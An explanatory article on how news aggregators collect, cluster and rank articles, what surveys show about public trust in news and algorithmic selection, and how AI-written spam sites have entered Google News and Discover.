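# How automated systems choose the news: aggregation, ranking and public trust

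## What a news aggregator does and why its choices matter

A news aggregator collects articles from many publishers and presents a selection of them in one place. Examples include Google News, Apple News and Techmeme. Most aggregators do little or no reporting of their own. They contribute the selection, which matters because publishers put many thousands of articles online every day and a phone screen has room for three or four headlines. Software makes most of these choices, sometimes alone and sometimes with human editors.

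### From a publisher's feed to the reader's screen

In an invented example, a regional farming newspaper reports at 9:04 one morning that inspectors have found a new strain of wheat rust, a fungus that destroys grain, in two districts far outside its usual range. Aggregators differ in the details, but the article generally has to get through five stages before a reader sees it.

The newspaper publishes a feed, a machine-readable list of its newest articles. Feeds often use a format called RSS, which the browser company Netscape introduced in 1999. Each entry has a headline and a link, usually a publication time, and perhaps a sentence of description. The aggregator's software fetches the feed every few minutes, compares it with the previous copy and finds one new entry. Some services also crawl publishers' websites for links.

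The aggregator next checks the source. Some aggregators carry only publishers that a person has approved, while others admit any site that meets certain technical and editorial rules. If the farming newspaper is not on the list, the aggregator drops its article, however good it is.

Suppose the newspaper is on the list. The software compares the article's text with other recent articles to find any about the same event. Two other outlets have written about the fungus, so the software adds the article to their cluster, which most services call a story. If it had found no match, it would have started a new cluster.

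The aggregator then scores the cluster to rank it against the day's other stories, and scores each article inside it to decide which outlet's version appears at the top. The farming newspaper broke the story, but a national broadcaster's shorter rewrite may well take the top spot.

Finally, the aggregator displays each story, traditionally as the publisher's own headline with a link and a line or two of text. Some newer services instead show a headline or summary that a language model (an AI system trained on text) has written from several articles, and a reader may never open any of them.

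A mistake at one stage carries through to the next. An outlet that the aggregator has rejected adds nothing to a story's article count, and a cluster that the software has wrongly split in two looks half as big as it should. In September 2008, a mistake that carried through in this way cost United Airlines about a billion dollars in market value, and the company never quite regained all of it. An old Chicago Tribune article about United's 2002 bankruptcy filing appeared among the most-viewed items on the website of a sister newspaper, the Sun-Sentinel in Florida. Google News's software found the link on its next pass and listed the article as new, although it had been accurate only in 2002. A firm called Income Security Advisors took it for fresh news and passed it to Bloomberg News, whose headlines reach traders directly.

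### What counted as important before computers

Scholars of journalism call this kind of selection gatekeeping. The classic study is David Manning White's *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950). White asked an editor at a small American newspaper to spend a week saving all the news agency copy he rejected and writing down his reasons. The editor printed about a tenth of the copy he received. Many of his reasons for rejecting the rest were practical, such as lack of space. Others reflected his taste or politics. He disliked suicide stories, for instance, and threw out items he considered propaganda.

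White could ask the editor for his reasons, but that is harder with software. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, point out that tools that alert journalists to possible stories now affect their gatekeeping role, often without making clear how the gatekeeping works.

Gatekeeping matters to the public mainly because of a second finding, known as agenda-setting, that news coverage influences which issues people consider important. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues they thought most important. They also measured how much attention the newspapers, magazines and television news serving those voters gave to each issue. They reported in 1972 that the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.96,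 where 1 would be a perfect match. The usual interpretation is that the news media strongly influence which issues people think about but have limited power over their opinions.

Evidence from one town, 100 people and a handful of broad issues is thin, and a correlation cannot rule out that editors were following their audience. Later experiments helped with the second problem. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder showed volunteers edited television newscasts over a week. Viewers whose newscasts contained extra reports on weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem. The order and quantity of news can therefore change public priorities even when every report is true, so an aggregator's front page has some influence whatever its owner intends.

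Researchers call the criteria journalists use to choose stories "news values". Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge gave the best-known early account of them in 1965, after studying how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. For example, an event is more likely to be reported if it is large, sudden, unambiguous and negative, if it involves powerful countries or famous people, and if it runs its course between one edition and the next.

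In 2001, Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested the list of news values against more than a thousand stories in three British national newspapers. They found many stories that it explained poorly, including items about celebrities, light entertainment, good news and causes the newspaper itself was promoting. They drew up ten values of their own, which they had revised into fifteen by 2017. The revised list includes "shareability", the likelihood that readers will pass a story on through social media.

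These lists describe what editors printed, which can differ from what deserved printing. The wheat fungus spreads over months, involves nobody famous and has no single dramatic day, so it scores poorly on most of the 1965 factors, yet it could raise the price of bread on several continents. A programmer who wants software to find "the important news" therefore has no agreed definition to copy from journalism.

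### Four stand-ins for importance

What programmers do instead is measure something else and let it stand in for importance. Four such measures recur.

- **Coverage** is the number of separate articles or outlets reporting an event. The assumption is that many editors, deciding independently, will notice what matters.
- **Standing of the source** usually takes the form of a source rank, a number that the aggregator gives each publisher and uses to move its articles up or down.
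- **Readers' clicks**, together with reading time, shares and similar traces, make up what the industry calls engagement signals.
- **A model's judgment of consequences** is the newest of the four. A language model reads the article and returns a significance score for how much the event matters.

This example uses a hypothetical day with only four events, and all the numbers below are invented. A storm closes a large city's airports. A leading financial newspaper reveals that a bank has hidden its losses, and a few other respected outlets then report the story. Police arrest a film star. The fungus is found in the wheat.

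| Event | Articles | Average source rank (0–10) | Clicks | Significance score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm closes airports | 410 | 5.0 | 90,000 | 4 |
| Bank hid its losses | 12 | 9.5 | 40,000 | 6 |
| Film star arrested | 150 | 4.0 | 600,000 | 2 |
| Wheat fungus spreads | 7 | 6.0 | 3,000 | 8 |

Each column gives a defensible front page, but the lead story differs in all of them. The storm leads when stories are ranked by coverage, the bank when they are ranked by source rank, the film star when they are ranked by clicks, and the fungus when they are ranked by the language model's score.

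Real systems usually combine several measures, but this does not solve the problem. Suppose the software adds up each event's positions in the four columns, and the lowest total wins. The storm (1st, 3rd, 2nd and 3rd) and the bank (3rd, 1st, 3rd and 2nd) tie on 9, and the other two events tie on 11. If clicks count twice, the storm leads with 11 against the bank's 12. If the significance score counts twice instead, the bank leads with 11 and the storm has 12. The top story changes only because someone changed a weight.

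Bastian and colleagues similarly describe the designer's task as choosing which features of an article or a reader to consider, how to weigh them, and what the system should optimise for. They are particularly wary of clicks. A popularity ranking is easy to build, but people can manipulate it with artificial clicks and likes, and it relies on the questionable assumption that the most popular stories are also the most relevant to society. If the service also uses personalisation, which shows readers different articles based on their behaviour or stated interests, there may be no common front page to argue about.

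Rankings also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone with the click counts could reproduce a most-read list by hand. A formula with published weights can also be checked, though it takes longer. Developers can rewrite a language model's instructions in many ways, but even experts cannot trace how the model gets from an article to its output. The model may score an article 8 and supply a paragraph of reasons, but there is no guarantee that those reasons produced the score.

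### From keyword matching to language models

NewsNow, a British service, began in 1997 with fewer than ten sources. Its software matched breaking articles against keywords for each topic and listed the links, so readers mostly had to judge for themselves which stories were important.

Google News, conceived by the Google engineer Krishna Bharat, followed in September 2002. It grouped articles from different publishers into stories and used software to decide which stories went on top. People could add publishers to the pool, but no editor arranged the page. This was unusual. The older Yahoo News still combined automatic crawlers with human editors in 2005. By 2013 Google News was drawing on more than 50,000 publishers.

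Gabe Rivera launched the technology news aggregator Techmeme in September 2005 under the name tech.memeorandum. Its software ranked stories by signals such as their age and how many other pages linked to them, with safeguards against sudden bursts of links from a few people. Techmeme added human editors in December 2008 to manage the mix of headlines, and more joined the following year. Rivera's political news aggregator, Memeorandum, still runs without human editors.

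Apple News launched in 2015 as an app for iPhones and iPads. It also combines human and automated selection, with Apple's editors picking the top stories and algorithms filling other parts of the app, including the sections that depend on what each reader follows and opens.

The newest aggregators use language models. News Minimalist, which started in 2023, uses one to score articles for significance and shows readers the few that score highest. Kagi News, launched by the search company Kagi in 2025, draws on a public list of feeds and publishes a daily digest with summaries written by a language model. Both present themselves as a remedy for feeds designed to capture attention and for the wider distrust of news found in surveys. People still shape the results by writing the model's instructions and choosing which feeds to include, but no editor has to look at a story before it appears.

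### How many people get their news this way

Good figures for aggregators alone are scarce. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) has the newest American numbers, from a survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026, but it does not list aggregators separately. Seventy per cent said they got news from search engines at least sometimes, up from 63% a year earlier. The share was 66% for news websites or apps, 59% for social media, 34% for email newsletters, 32% for podcasts and 15% for AI chatbots. Someone who uses Apple News probably counts it as a news app, and someone who reads Google News might call it a website or a search engine, so these larger categories include the audience for aggregators.

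Search engines also rank articles that other people have published, but they do so in response to a reader's request. Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, finds that people often search to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true, which suggests that many have already come across the story elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* reports that in December 2025, 36% of US adults typically went first to their preferred news organisation for more information about a breaking event, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media.

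Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of Americans at least sometimes get news from chatbots, up from 9% in 2025. But 65% never do, and only 1% name chatbots as their preferred source. Among those who ever get news this way, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, asked people in 45 markets how they use chatbots for news. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use in 33 of those markets. Some 34% used chatbots to summarise news and 30% to make it easier to understand. About a third asked the chatbot to assess whether a news source was reliable, a judgment that an aggregator makes for the reader when it accepts or rejects a publisher. The pattern varies by country, and the Institute singles out Taiwan and South Korea as places where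 many people are already used to getting their news from aggregators.

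## Public belief that news is biased or fake

Surveys confirm that people distrust the news, a problem some aggregators promise to remedy, but how much distrust a survey finds depends heavily on the question. Few pollsters have asked about the selection of stories, the part of the news that an aggregator controls.

### Trust in the news up to 2026

The longest series of polls comes from the American company Gallup, which asks how much people trust the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately, and fairly" (Semafor, *Americans' trust in media hits new low, poll finds*, 2025). Gallup counts "a great deal" and "a fair amount" as trust. The share who gave either answer was 68% in 1972, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). It fell to 44% in 2004, and Fortune (2025) reports that it has not reached a majority since.

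Gallup's newest survey, conducted from 1 to 17 September 2026, found that trust in the media had risen from a record low the year before (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*).

| Share who trust the mass media | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 28% | 33% |
| Republicans | 8% | 22% |
| Independents | 27% | 31% |
| Democrats | 51% | 50% |

Gallup's report *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. The 2025 sample was 1,000 people, and a five-point rise between samples of that size is barely larger than sampling error. The 14-point rise among Republicans is much less likely to be sampling error. Republican trust had not gone above 21% since 2015, according to FOX 13 News' *Americans' trust in media plunges to new low of 28%, data suggests* (2025). The survey question cannot show why so many Republicans changed their minds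 in a year when Democrats hardly did. The news may have changed, or the politics around it, or the outlets people think of when they hear "mass media".

Pew Research Center asks a softer question about how much people trust the information they get from national news organisations. In October 2025 it reported that 56% of US adults had at least some trust in that information, twice Gallup's figure for that autumn. The two results are compatible, because a person can have some trust in what journalists report and still doubt that they report it fully and fairly.

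The Reuters Institute asks people whether they can trust most news most of the time. In 2026, 37% said they could, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, and trust fell in 29 of them. The survey runs online, so it misses people without internet access. Trust also varies widely by country. In 2025, it was 67% in Finland and 22% in Greece.

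### The "fake news" polls of 2018

Two American surveys from early 2018 asked more directly about biased and fake news. The results are old, but they are striking and easy to misread.

Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism projects, surveyed 1,440 members of Gallup's panel between 5 February and 11 March 2018. They asked people to estimate what percentage of the news they saw was "misinformation". Their report, *Americans' Views of Misinformation in the News and How to Counteract It* (2018), defines misinformation as stories that are made up or impossible to verify but appear accurate. The survey also asked about biased and inaccurate news, and the World Economic Forum's *Chart of the day* (2018) reports those answers.

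| Average estimate of how much news is... | Television, newspapers and radio | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 62% | 80% |
| Inaccurate | 44% | 64% |
| Misinformation | 39% | 65% |

These percentages are averages of people's guesses, and nobody checked them against actual articles. People also tend to overstate small percentages when asked to guess them, such as the share of immigrants in their country, so the method probably pushes the numbers up. The guesses also differed widely by party. Republicans estimated the share of misinformation in traditional news at 51% on average, and Democrats at 23%.

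The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2018) polled 803 adults by telephone between 2 and 5 March 2018, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It asked whether traditional major news sources such as television and newspapers "ever report fake news stories". 31% said they did so regularly and 46% occasionally. The total of 77% was up from 63% a year earlier, and included 61% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans. Of all respondents, 42% thought these outlets did it on purpose to push an agenda, while 26% blamed accidents or poor fact-checking.

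The interviewers then asked what people meant by "fake news". Only 25% applied the term solely to stories with wrong facts, while for 65% it also covered "how news outlets make editorial decisions about what they choose to report". People had answered the earlier question using their own definitions, so the 77% includes some who were complaining about story choice and is not the share of Americans who thought that major outlets invented things.

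In Gallup's yearly series, overall trust was 45% in 2018, when Democratic trust peaked at 76%. Democratic trust has since fallen 26 points, so distrust is no longer concentrated so heavily in one party. The share of Americans who see "a great deal" of political bias in news coverage rose from 25% in 1989 to 45% in the Knight Foundation's 2017 survey. Fortune (2023) reported that it had reached 55% by early 2023.

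### False facts, slanted wording and slanted selection

The word "biased" can refer to false facts, slanted wording or selective coverage. Suppose inspectors find wheat fungus in two districts, but the farming newspaper from the earlier example reports twelve. The report is then false. If the paper gets the number right but runs the headline "Bungling ministry lets blight run wild", the wording is slanted. The paper might also report every crop failure under one minister, accurately and in neutral language, but leave out all the good harvests. A reader could not detect this selective coverage from any single article.

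An aggregator repeats its publishers' factual errors and loaded wording, but it chooses which articles to show. A better ranking formula will not correct a wrong number in an article, and a front page can be lopsided even if every article on it passes a fact-check.

Most of the polls mix these faults. In Gallup's question, "fully" is about selection, "accurately" is about facts and "fairly" could be about wording or selection, but each person gives one answer for all three. The Gallup/Knight survey asked about bias and accuracy separately, but respondents rarely told them apart when rating particular outlets. Poynter (2018) reports that the main exceptions were large newspapers such as the New York Times and the Washington Post, which people generally rated as accurate but biased. Pew Research Center's *Partisans Remain Sharply Divided in Their Attitudes About the News Media* (2018) similarly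 found that most Americans expected the news in general to be accurate, and that most also thought news organisations took sides.

Monmouth's question about definitions comes closest to measuring concern about selection, but it shows only that people call slanted selection "fake news", not how often they think it happens.

### Does perceived bias follow the content?

Experiments suggest that readers have only a limited ability to detect bias, so surveys may not be a reliable guide to which outlets and stories an aggregator should show.

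In a classic 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut by a Lebanese militia allied with Israel. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable. Within each group, students who knew more about the crisis saw more bias.

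Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. The researchers proposed two explanations. People who are sure of their side's case may see an even-handed report as unfair because it gives the other side too much credit. They may also notice and remember the hostile parts more. The experiment shows that complaints from both sides are poor evidence about content, and that even a perfectly balanced front page would probably attract such complaints. It does not prove that the reports were balanced, since one group could have been closer to the truth.

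An outlet's name affects judgments too. Gallup and the Knight Foundation tested this with NewsLens, a news aggregator they built for research. They reported the first experiment in *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018). They invited 25,000 people to read recent articles from seven outlets and rate each article's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. About 3,400 took part. The software randomly assigned each person to see the outlet's name or not, and to see photographs or not. These are some of the average ratings from people who saw no photographs.

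| Outlet | Democrats, name hidden | Democrats, name shown | Republicans, name hidden | Republicans, name shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.86 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 2.16 |
| Associated Press | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.02 | 2.58 |
| Fox News | 3.26 | 2.10 | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Breitbart News | 2.70 | 1.22 | 2.83 | 3.63 |

Democrats and Republicans rated Fox News articles almost the same when the outlet's name was hidden, but almost two points apart when it was shown. But Democrats rated New York Times articles a full point higher than Republicans did even without the name, so something in the articles themselves divided those readers. The pattern was less clear when photographs appeared. Republicans then rated Breitbart articles about the same whether they saw the name (3.10) or not (3.15).

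The second experiment ran from July to November 2020, during the US presidential campaign, with 1,550 users and 11 outlets. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021) compares how partisans rated outlets on their own side and on the other side. The gap was 1.37 stars when readers could see the source and 0.51 when they could not, so seeing the source accounted for well over half of it. Most of that effect came from lower ratings of outlets on the other side, which fell from 3.63 stars to 2.83 when the source was shown. Ratings of outlets on the readers' own side hardly changed, going from 4.14 to 4.20.

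Readers were much less partisan in what they opened. When sources were visible, a typical partisan who clicked on 100 articles would have chosen 36 from friendly outlets, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from hostile ones. Someone running an aggregator and looking only at clicks might therefore conclude that readers are content with a mixed page, even though they distrust about a third of what they open.

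Gallup and Knight see common ground in the ratings because the average score other readers gave an article helped predict a new reader's rating. But when the researchers used only ratings from people outside the reader's party, a one-point higher average score was associated with a rating only 0.19 points higher in 2020, and there was no significant relationship in 2017.

The 2020 participants had also volunteered through an open online recruitment campaign, so they may not resemble the public. Because people rated single articles, NewsLens could test their reactions to facts and wording, but not whether they notice what an outlet leaves out.

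Readers seem to worry more about bias in other people's news than in their own. In Gallup/Knight Foundation (2020), 64% of Americans were more concerned about bias in the news others were getting, and 34% about bias in their own. Yet 57% saw at least a fair amount of bias in the source they relied on most.

### How much false news people encounter

The guess that 39% of traditional news is misinformation looks far too high compared with measurements of what people read and watch. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler recorded the web browsing of a sample of Americans around the 2016 election. They estimated that 44% of adults visited at least one untrustworthy website in that period, but that such sites supplied only about 6% of the news articles people read. Ryan Moore and colleagues found that the share of people visiting such sites fell to 26% around the 2020 election. Jennifer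 Allen and colleagues included television and mobile phones, and estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. News of all kinds made up about 14%, so about 1% of the news they consumed was fake.

These studies and the survey measure slightly different things. The researchers counted visits to websites on lists of untrustworthy publishers, so a false claim in an ordinary newspaper did not count. Scott Maier asked people who appeared in stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and reported in 2005 that they found errors in 61% of them. Many were misquotations, wrong details or what the person considered a misleading emphasis. A reader could defend a high estimate of misinformation if the term includes all of these errors, but not if it means only invented stories, at least on evidence that predates cheap machine-written articles.

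This suggests that an aggregator that blocks fabricated news protects readers from a fairly rare but potentially serious problem. Blocking it is unlikely to satisfy people whose real complaint is slant.

### Do people prefer an algorithm to an editor?

Neil Thurman and colleagues published the largest comparison in 2019, using answers that the Reuters Institute had collected from 53,314 people in 26 countries in 2016. About 36% agreed that automatic selection based on what they had read before was a good way to get news. 30% said the same of selection by editors and journalists, and 22% of selection based on what friends had read. When the Institute repeated the questions in 2023, the figures had fallen to 30%, 27% and 19%.

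Algorithms were ahead both times, but by only three points in 2023, and without majority support. The question was also about a "good way to get news", which is different from trust, since someone may like a personalised page for its football coverage without trusting it.

Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied how people navigate news on social media, using surveys and focus groups from Germany, Spain, the UK and the US. They found that people who doubted selection by algorithms tended to doubt selection by editors too, often because they assumed that every selector had its own interests. They called this generalised scepticism. If that is right, many readers who stop trusting editors will not trust software instead.

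Americans in 2018 were even less favourable to personalised news than respondents in the 26-country survey. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *Major Internet Companies as News Editors* (2018) surveyed 1,203 adults in May and June 2018. Asked to choose, 73% wanted internet companies to show everyone the same news topics, and 22% wanted topics chosen to match each person's interests and online activity. The difference between the surveys may come partly from the wording, because the American question mentioned that the companies would use people's browsing and search history.

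The same survey measured whether people believe automated selection is politically neutral. It found that 43% of respondents, including 66% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats, thought a major reason the company showed certain items to certain people was to promote a political agenda it favoured. Republicans trusted traditional media least, so in theory they had the most to gain from an alternative to editors, yet they were also the most suspicious of automated selection.

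In their survey about misinformation, Gallup and the Knight Foundation also asked whose ratings of news organisations people would trust. A panel of journalists would be trusted at least a fair amount by 63%, compared with 33% for internet companies and 15% for users. People who distrust "the media" may still prefer a journalist's judgment to that of internet companies or other users.

Newer surveys include questions about AI. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, about a fifth of people were interested in AI that recommended stories better, and slightly more wanted AI summaries. Press Gazette reports that in 2026 a fifth trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted news in general. In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbot answers. But answering a question is a different task from choosing the day's top stories, and none of these surveys covered a system that gives every reader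 the same page, with stories ranked by a language model's estimate of their importance.

### The case for trusting a formula

Companies that run news aggregators describe their motives differently. Kagi's introduction to Kagi News says "News is broken" and promises "diversity over echo chambers". Ground News, which shows how outlets of different political leanings cover an event, invites readers to see every side of a story. Verity separates the facts of a story from the competing narratives about it. In its early years, Google told readers that Google News picked sources without regard to political viewpoint or ideology.

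Much of this rests on the argument that readers see editors as biased and a formula has no party affiliation, so readers should trust the formula's selection.

Surveys support the claim that readers see editors as biased. But the hostile media effect and NewsLens suggest that a good part of this perception comes from readers' own loyalties and outlets' reputations. Replacing the editor does not remove either. A committed reader will still think the page favours the other side, and will still recognise the outlets on it.

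It is true that a formula has no party, but its results can still favour one. Suppose an aggregator ranks events by how many of its 100 outlets report them. Sixty of the outlets lean left and forty lean right. Assume that 80% of outlets report a scandal that hurts the other side and 30% report one that hurts their own. A scandal on the right then appears in 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3 = 60 outlets. An equally serious scandal on the left appears in 60 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.8 = 50. The scandal on the right ranks higher, although the formula contains nothing about politics and treats every outlet equally. The tilt comes from the list of publishers, which somebody chose. (How far real aggregators lean is a matter for audits.)

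Readers also want more from an editor than political neutrality. Ranking by clicks favoured no party, but it put the story about the film star's arrest above the one about the wheat fungus.

Despite these objections, a fixed formula has the more modest advantage of applying the same rule to every story, whereas an editor's judgment can be affected by tiredness or dislike of a politician. If the company publishes the rule and the list of sources, critics can point to the exact choice they object to. This openness is a reason to trust a formula more than an editor who gives no reasons, but it does not apply when the company keeps its formula secret.

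Another approach is to show several outlets' versions of a story, which does not require readers to believe that anyone is neutral. In the 2018 misinformation survey, Gallup/Knight Foundation asked which measures would be very effective at limiting misinformation. Similar shares of Democrats (28%), independents (32%) and Republicans (30%) said this of links to more stories on the same topic from other organisations. For giving more prominence to organisations with high trustworthiness ratings, the shares were 39% of Democrats but only 15% of Republicans.

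## How publishers get into the feed, and how false and machine-written articles get in with them

An aggregator can rank only the articles it collects. In the invented scandal example, a list with more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets was enough to tilt the results of a neutral formula. Google News finds its publishers automatically, Kagi News uses a public list that anyone can propose changes to, and News Minimalist buys most of its articles in bulk.

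### Three ways onto the list

Until 2019, a publisher that wanted to appear in Google News had to submit its site, and Google's reviewers accepted or rejected it. That year, Google's software began considering any site it found, although publishers could still set up a page for their publication by hand. The change led to years of confusion about who gets in, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Publisher Center to stop allowing you to add publications*. Google stopped letting publishers set up new pages on 25 April 2024, according to its *An update on publication pages* (2024). In late March 2025, it also stopped using the feeds that publishers had submitted and began generating every publication page itself. Google (2025) said this would make the process simpler for publishers and that the same content would remain eligible.

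Google's content rules still require publishers to be open about who owns the site and who wrote each article, and ban sites that misrepresent their ownership, main purpose or country of origin. A site that follows the rules is eligible, but Google does not promise to show its articles. A publisher that never appears may find it hard to tell whether the software has rejected it, missed it or ranked it too low for anyone to see.

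Kagi keeps its list of feeds on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit files, and anyone can propose a new feed. Kagi asks contributors to check that a feed works and has new articles daily, and to avoid gossip and sites written mainly to attract search traffic. Kagi's staff maintain most of the core categories, such as World and Business, and volunteers supply the rest. When a reader wondered why the app had categories for wrestling and cycling, Kagi explained that fans of those sports had contributed the feeds.

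A category also needs at least 25 feeds before Kagi will show it. This prevents one or two outlets from supplying a whole page, but a small region with ten local newspapers cannot have its own category.

News Minimalist relies on commercial services that collect articles from many publishers and sell access to them. Its author, posting as yakhinvadim in a January 2025 *Show HN* discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, said he added feeds from prominent outlets that those services missed. He had not expected so much junk, and estimated that his software threw out about a third of the articles it received. Some of the junk was low-quality machine-written text, often called "AI slop". But he also listed opinion articles, weekly round-ups and pieces about events from 50 years ago, so much of the discarded third was probably not fake news but ordinary journalism that did not suit a page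 about today's events.

Outsiders can inspect Kagi's list line by line and see who changed it, unlike Google's pool or the bought feeds, whose sellers have already chosen the publishers.

### Language, country, paywalls and licences

News Minimalist says it collects news in the 12 most widely spoken languages, so a Finnish newspaper's scoop gets in only when someone reports it in one of those languages. Kagi once told contributors not to mix languages within a category, according to an older copy of its instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *Kite*. It now translates everything and encourages mixing, so a page about Switzerland can draw on both German-language and French-language newspapers.

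Google matches articles to each reader's language and region. Google (2026) said a February 2026 update to Google Discover, a personalised feed in the Google app and on Android phones, would also show people more articles from websites based in their own country. That should make it harder for a spammer in one country to reach readers in another, but it could also hide a good foreign outlet that knows more about an event.

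The effect of paywalls is less clear. Google states on its help page that they have no impact on "usability", one of its ranking factors. But when the technology news site 404 Media asked in January 2024 why its articles were missing from Google News, Google pointed out that the site was new and had a paywall, according to Gizmodo's *Google Sheds Responsibility for AI Sites Dominating Search Results*. Both statements could be true, since a paywall might hide text that the software needs to judge relevance, but a publisher reading the help page would not expect this.

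Kagi reads only what publishers put in their feeds, and it notes that some include whole articles while others give just a title or summary. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has good reason to include only the headline, while a free site full of advertising can include whole articles. The language model that writes Kagi's summaries then has more text from the free site to use.

Licensing matters most to services that republish whole articles, such as Microsoft's MSN, because they need the publisher's permission. Services that only show links usually do not need it, but the law can change that. Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014 after a new law required aggregators to pay publishers for even short extracts. It reopened the service in 2022, after the law changed again.

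### Old names and copied articles

Search and news software tends to favor websites with a history. People who want to place bad articles in an aggregator can therefore buy an established website instead of building up a new one.

404 Media reported in January 2024 that Examiner.com, a domain that had once belonged to a real news service, was using AI under new owners to reword other outlets' articles, and that the results appeared in Google News searches. A person who answered the site's email confirmed the practice and called it an experiment. Despite the site's presence in Google News, he said the experiment was failing, with more than 400 stories and fewer than 1,000 visits.

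Other sites in the investigation copied just as crudely. Worldtimetodays.com reworked an article about Star Wars so mechanically that it addressed "war of stars fans". The article's listed author had published more than 40 articles in 24 hours. Searches for a company that 404 Media had investigated returned other people's rewrites of 404 Media's work but not the original.

Google replied that it judged content by its quality rather than how it was made, and that it treated automatically generated content made mainly to rank well as spam. After 404 Media asked for comment, some of the copied articles disappeared from the search results, but Google would not confirm that it had removed them.

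Buying a working news site is more effective than buying an abandoned name. In September 2026, the technology magazine Futurism exposed Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought struggling outlets and filled them with AI articles under invented experts' names. In *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report that its publications, including Space Daily and Silicon Canals, often filled the top of Google News's "For You" tab. Several slight variations on one story would crowd out other outlets. Google gave Futurism a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action until the exposé appeared. Brown Brothers Media has since stopped publishing, at least for now.

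### False stories in Google Discover

Discover matters more to publishers than Google News. It supplied more than two-thirds of the traffic that Google sent to the largest news websites in mid-2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025). Discover can show almost anything that Google has indexed and that meets its standards, whether or not a news organisation published it.

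Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology news site Next, explained to Waugh how spammers get into the feed. Most buy an expired domain that Google News or Discover used to show. They install a page design that loads quickly on phones, look for topics that are rising on social networks, and have AI write several articles with large pictures and alarming headlines. To create what they call the "spark", they then post the links in Facebook groups or pay for fake clicks, so that Discover's software rates the article as popular and shows it to real readers. The spammers earn money from advertisements on their own pages, which Google itself often supplies.

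In October 2025 the method worked on a large scale in Britain. A false story about new driving licence rules for people over 62 had an estimated 41 million views, and two about a higher state pension age had more than 10 million, as Waugh (2025) reported in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*. The estimates come from commercial tools that monitor Discover from outside, and 41 million is well over half the British population. The exact number therefore deserves caution, but even a tenth of it would be a large audience.

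Google said its systems kept the vast majority of such material out. In November, it said it was working on a fix after a false story about free television licences, published by a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject", reached the top of the feed.

France has had the problem for longer, and researchers there have measured it better. The audience measurement company Médiamétrie tracked machine-written news sites that had been among Discover's 1,000 most recommended sites. In *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, Krug and Manach (2025) counted 15.7 million visitors to these sites in October 2025, about a quarter of the population. In 77% of cases, people had visited a Google site just before. GESTE, the French online publishers' association, reported in a press release, *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), that the number of visitors had risen to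 23 million by April 2026. Some of the increase may be because the newer study also included sites that MSN had recommended.

In October 2025, people who opened machine-written sites spent an average of 1 minute 15 seconds a day on them, while visitors to news sites in general spent over 11 minutes. Multiplying these times by the number of daily visitors shows that the machine-written sites received only about 1% as much total reading time. Although many people saw these sites, they had not replaced ordinary news.

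### How many machine-written news sites there are

Next's count is the largest, at nearly 15,000 sites in July 2026. Manach started the count in early 2024 after noticing news sites he had never seen before.

| Date | Sites on Next's list |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 75 |
| February 2025 | 1,000 |
| July 2025 | more than 4,000 |
| December 2025 | 8,900 |
| July 2026 | nearly 15,000 |

Manach looks for signs such as authors who appear nowhere else online and photographs without a named photographer or agency, as Waugh (2025) explains in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*. Many articles were translations from real news sites or paraphrases of journalists' work, meant to avoid detection as duplicates, according to The Media Online. The list includes sites that AI writes only in part, and most are in French because Manach has searched French-language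 sites. He has also found more sites because he has more helpers and better methods, so the table exaggerates how fast the sites have multiplied.

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, uses a narrower definition. It requires clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of a site's content, and strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight. The site must also look to an ordinary reader like the work of human journalists, and must not clearly disclose its use of AI.

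NewsGuard first counted machine-written news sites in April 2023 and found 49. Its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. That method catches only publishers who leave such phrases in. Since March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) has used detection software from Pangram Labs to flag suspicious sites, which analysts then review. The count had reached 3,006 that month and was growing by 300 to 500 a month, according to The Decoder.

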